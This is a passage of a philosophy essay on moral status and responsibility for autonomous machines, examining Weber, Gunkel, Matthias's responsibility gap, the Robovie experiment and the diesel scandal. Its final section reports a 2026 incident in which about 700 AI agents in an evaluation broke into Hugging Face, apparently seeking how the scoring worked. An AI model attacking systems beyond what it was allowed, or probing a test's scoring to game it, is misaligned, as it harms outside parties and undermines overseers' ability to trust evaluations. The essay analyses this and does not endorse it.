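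Realists also disagree about which facts matter. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in "AI wellbeing" that some AI systems may have lives that go well or badly for them even without consciousness, because they have something like desires, which can be satisfied or frustrated. On this view, finding out that a robot feels nothing would not settle whether it has moral status.

David Gunkel rejects the approach that derives a being's moral standing from its properties. He draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom the encounter with another comes before any knowledge of what the other is. On this view, people find themselves responding to a being without first checking whether it is conscious, and they list its properties later. Coeckelbergh also rejects the properties approach and focuses on moral relations instead.

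This is close to Weber's interest in the encounter, but he can resist the conclusion. Krotz points out that a person can have a relationship with a place or a dead parent, because a relationship requires only a lasting inner image of them. The owner's relationship with a robot dog may therefore be real even though the robot contributes only four sets of photographs and a sorting procedure. But it doesn't follow that anyone can wrong the robot, just as having a relationship with a childhood home doesn't mean one can wrong it by repainting it.

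Gunkel has an answer to the case of Lydia that the simple treatment reading lacks. He can say that her claim on Mann arose when she stood in front of him, whatever the court thought of her. That gives the right result, but he then has to explain why a chair in the same room made no such claim. If the explanation is that Lydia could suffer and protest, his account makes moral status depend on properties after all.

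### Human specialness in the 2025 book

In *Künstliche Intelligenz und Kränkung*, subtitled "The loss of human specialness", Weber places AI in a series of blows to human pride that began when Copernicus moved humanity out of the centre of the universe and continued when humans lost their special status among living things. Sigmund Freud used the word *Kränkung* for such blows in 1917 and counted his own theory of the unconscious among them. Weber thinks that claims of machine consciousness, such as Blake Lemoine's, shifted the public debate from jobs and business models to what distinguishes humans from animals and machines.

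He does not seem alarmed by this. He cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's idea that people need not exalt themselves to see how wonderful the world is. One of his chapter headings contains the words "loss, humiliation or the insight into non-specialness", and "insight" suggests that humans may really be less special than they thought.

His view of machines appears not to have changed. In the book's introduction, he remarks that films such as *The Terminator* reveal more about people and their institutions than about AI, which extends his earlier interest in ascription to people's fear of AI. His own worries, none of which requires a machine to have a will of its own, are fake news, the resources the technology uses, and AI as a tool for people who already have power.

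The emphasis on humans is new, and it creates some difficulty for the 2018 chapter. The case against machine ethics relies on a contrast between people, who have autonomy, and machines, to which people only ascribe it. OTH Regensburg's notice of the book describes AI as shaking the image of humans as unique and self-determined beings. If that image is partly flattery, then human autonomy is also partly ascribed, and Weber needs to explain why ascribing autonomy to humans is better founded than ascribing it to machines.

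The philosopher and psychiatrist Fuchs gives a reason of this kind in *Verteidigung des Menschen*. He objects to the picture of humans as products of data and algorithms, and bases his humanism on the living body and its freedom. Weber could adopt this contrast between people and machines and still give up the claim that humans are special, because cats and bats have living bodies too.

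## Who is responsible when an autonomous system does harm

If Weber is right that machines cannot be moral agents, a machine is never to blame for the harm it does. Either some human is to blame, or nobody is. Nothing Weber says about machines implies that a human must be to blame, though people tend to assume so. Lightning isn't a moral agent either, and often nobody is to blame for the damage it does.

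### Where Weber looks for responsibility

Weber worked on responsibility in computing long before he wrote about autonomous machines. In 2003 he and eleven others, as the German Informatics Society's working group on responsibility, published draft ethical guidelines for the society. Such guidelines set out what computing professionals owe to clients, users and the public. Weber also had doubts about these codes, and had published an article on their limits in 2002.

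In his later work, Weber also considers the people around the machine. The 2018 handbook entry he wrote with Zoglauer pairs machine ethics with the ethics of technology, an older field concerned with what engineers, companies and users owe to those a technology affects. In 2020 he and three colleagues wrote in the title of a commentary that medical AI applications "are no stand-alone systems but part of an ecosystem". The 2024 issue of the journal *TATuP* on AI for decision support, which Weber edited with Diana Schneider, lists "agency constellations" among its topics. Such a constellation includes the doctor who follows a program's recommendation, the hospital that bought the program and the company that trained it.

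MEESTAR, the evaluation model he uses in care technology, applies this approach before any harm occurs. Participants rate a planned system on seven dimensions, including self-determination, safety and privacy, using four levels that run from harmless to unacceptable. They consider its effects on the individual, the organization and society, so whoever introduces the system must at least look for its dangers first.

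Weber's two essays for general readers are about the public debate. The 2019 essay criticizes that debate but calls it important in its subtitle. The 2020 essay is titled "The power of machine morality", and power is a natural concern for anyone who thinks machines have only the morality that people ascribe to them. If a hospital presents a program's ranking of patients as a moral judgment, patients may not think to ask who chose the criteria.

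All this suggests that Weber would hold people and institutions responsible. But when a doctor, a hospital and a software company have each contributed a little to a wrong diagnosis, each can blame the other two, and all three may escape responsibility.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a harder problem in his 2004 paper "The responsibility gap". He started from the traditional view that people are responsible for something only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing. So a driver is not to blame for a crash if a first, unexpected stroke took away their control, or if they didn't know that somebody had secretly cut their brakes.

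Suppose the manufacturer of the nursing-home robot replaces its fixed threshold with a program that learns when reminders work. The woman usually ignores the robot in the morning, so the program stops reminding her then. During a heatwave she collapses from dehydration. One could now argue as follows:

1. Someone is to blame for the collapse only if they had some control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
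2. The engineers wrote the learning procedure, but the program formed the rule about mornings in the woman's room, and they knew nothing about it.
3. The nurses could have switched the program off, but they didn't know about the rule either, so they had no reason to.
4. The robot followed the rule, but it is not a moral agent.
5. So nobody is to blame.

Matthias thought that society could either give up learning machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

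The second step is the weak one. The engineers didn't know about this particular rule, but they knew the program would form rules nobody had checked. They could have set a minimum number of reminders or had the robot alert a nurse. Similarly, a dog owner who lets a dangerous dog run loose is to blame for doing so, even though they cannot predict whom it will bite.

A real gap in responsibility remains if everyone took reasonable precautions and the machine then did something of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. How often this happens depends partly on how much caution people demand of manufacturers. Such cases should become rarer for any given type of machine, because a failure is easier to foresee once it has happened.

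The law can compensate victims even when nobody is morally responsible for the harm. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. So the woman could receive compensation for harm from a defect that nobody was to blame for.

Matthias argued in his dissertation that the law should treat automata as bearers of rights. But Reisener and Lehr (2012) report in *Andreas Matthias im Gespräch* that he firmly rejected the idea of war drones that act morally.

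### Keeping responsibility or passing it on

Someone who thinks that people ascribe agency to machines can respond to the responsibility gap in two ways. They can say that humans remain responsible, because humans do the ascribing and the machine has no agency of its own. Or they can say that people are free to ascribe agency to the machine and hold it responsible.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal version of the second response, in which the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" responsible for compensating for the damage they cause. A robot can pay only if somebody has given it money or insurance, so in practice this would be a way of arranging for people to pay.

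Weber has to reject the second response on moral blame. If it makes no sense to ask how a machine morally ought to act, nobody can sensibly blame one for acting wrongly. He could still accept electronic persons as a legal device, just as a ship can have a nationality.

That leaves him with the first response, but the reason given for it is poor. Ascribing agency to a machine doesn't make anyone responsible for what it does. A visitor who finds the care robot attentive is not to blame when the woman collapses. The engineers may be to blame because they built the program without a safe minimum, and they would be equally to blame if they had only ever thought of it as a timer. Weber's view of ascription gives him a reason not to blame the machine, but he needs the ordinary conditions of control and knowledge to show that a human is to blame.

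Ascription can still matter to the knowledge condition. If the robot says it is worried, nurses may come to rely on it and check on patients less often. Weber's 2013 paper implies that manufacturers should expect such effects, since how people treat a machine depends on what they take it to be. A manufacturer that chose the wording could not then excuse itself by saying the nurses had misunderstood the product.

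### Blaming a robot for a lost prize

People blame machines, at least a little. In a 2012 experiment, "Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?", the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues had 40 students each spend about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot. Robovie then wrongly told them they had not done well enough in a game to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held the robot morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it less accountable than they would a person but more than they would a vending machine.

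Robovie was not autonomous, because the researchers secretly controlled it from another room. The students blamed the robot for a decision its operators had made. They ascribed agency to something that lacks it, which shows how easily people can blame a machine for what somebody else did.

But the experiment doesn't show that blaming the robot made the students blame humans any less. People can blame both at once, just as a customer can be angry with both a rude waiter and the manager who hired him. The harm was also small, and students may be harsher or more lenient when a machine injures someone.

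Minjoo Joo's 2024 article "It's the AI's fault, not mine" links blame more directly to ascription. In three studies, people who attributed more of a mind to an AI system were more inclined to blame it for wrongdoing. A company that makes its product seem more human may therefore also give the public something to blame other than the company.

### Reserving the word "agent" for humans

Fritz and Brandt (2019) argue in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI* that only humans should count as agents or moral agents, because applying these words to technology makes it harder to settle who is responsible. They examine three rival theories and apply them to the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which a control unit in the cars recognized the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust more thoroughly during the test.

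The philosopher Luciano Floridi has the least demanding account of agency of the three. He considers a system an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions also have morally significant effects. A spam filter that learns can qualify if one looks only at the emails going in and out, but not if one also looks at its algorithm. Floridi does not hold such systems responsible, because they have no intentions. He calls them accountable, and suggests that people could respond to their offences by modifying, disconnecting or deleting them. People already do this to faulty lifts and old software without calling them moral agents, so it is unclear what the label adds.

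Deborah Johnson's theory is closer to Weber's position. She argues that people who delegate a task can hand over moral responsibility with it to another person, but not to a machine. A tax adviser who gets a return wrong may have acted irresponsibly, whereas tax software that makes the same mistake has malfunctioned. In a model she developed with Mario Verdicchio, designers, users and the machine bring about a result together. Under this model, anyone trying to establish who is responsible has to trace the result back through the designers and users until they find a human.

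Peter-Paul Verbeek thinks that neither people nor devices have moral agency on their own. His example is the ultrasound scan, which can present expectant parents with a decision about abortion that they would not otherwise have faced. He is right that technology changes which decisions people have to make. But the parents still have to decide, and they, not the scanner, can be asked to justify the decision.

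Fritz and Brandt agree with Weber about who can bear responsibility, but Weber's work on ascription gives a reason to doubt their remedy, a rule about vocabulary. The students in Kahn's study blamed Robovie without being told it was an agent, and such a rule would probably not have stopped them.

The diesel scandal also suggests that the word is not the main problem. As Fritz and Brandt themselves observe, the public hardly mentioned the control unit when looking for culprits. People asked about the supplier, the manufacturer, the authorities and even the customers, and it was still difficult to establish who had done what. A German court convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud in 2025, almost ten years after the scandal broke. There was no responsibility gap in Matthias's sense, because the unit did what people had programmed it to do, but it was hard to find out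 which people knew.

Their advice is more useful for official statements. A bank that writes "the system has declined your application" leaves out the people who chose the system and its criteria, but the applicant needs to know whom to complain to.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A 2026 case involves both talk of machines' motives and a lawsuit against their maker. Weber himself did not apply his view to it.

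In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

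On Weber's view, METR can ascribe motives to the agents without implying that they are guilty, while California holds the company responsible. Ascribing a motive is useful even if no agent really wanted anything, just as it helps a chess player to say that the program wants her rook. It lets developers predict that similar agents may look for information about scoring, and take precautions. METR's finding would also be hard to state without such language.

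California's allegation involves both conditions of responsibility: "foreseeable" concerns what OpenAI knew or should have known, and "safeguards" concerns what it could control. OpenAI is responsible if it had reason to expect that agents with hacking skills might attack outside systems and could have prevented it, even if it did not foresee that these agents would attack this platform. In that case, there is no responsibility gap. OpenAI's best moral defence would be that nobody had reason to expect behaviour of this kind. That defence would be much weaker next time, since OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

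The search for responsible humans is also shorter here than in the diesel scandal, because OpenAI both built and ran the agents. But it ends at a company, which has no body and feels no pain. A critic of Weber could argue that if a company can still be responsible for the break-in, a group of 700 agents can be too.

Weber's best answer is that a company contains people who can understand the accusation, be moved by it and change what the company does. If none of the agents can do the same, blaming them is pointless, however well they worked together. But this answer depends on what the agents are like, and we can't determine that from people's habit of ascribing motives to them.
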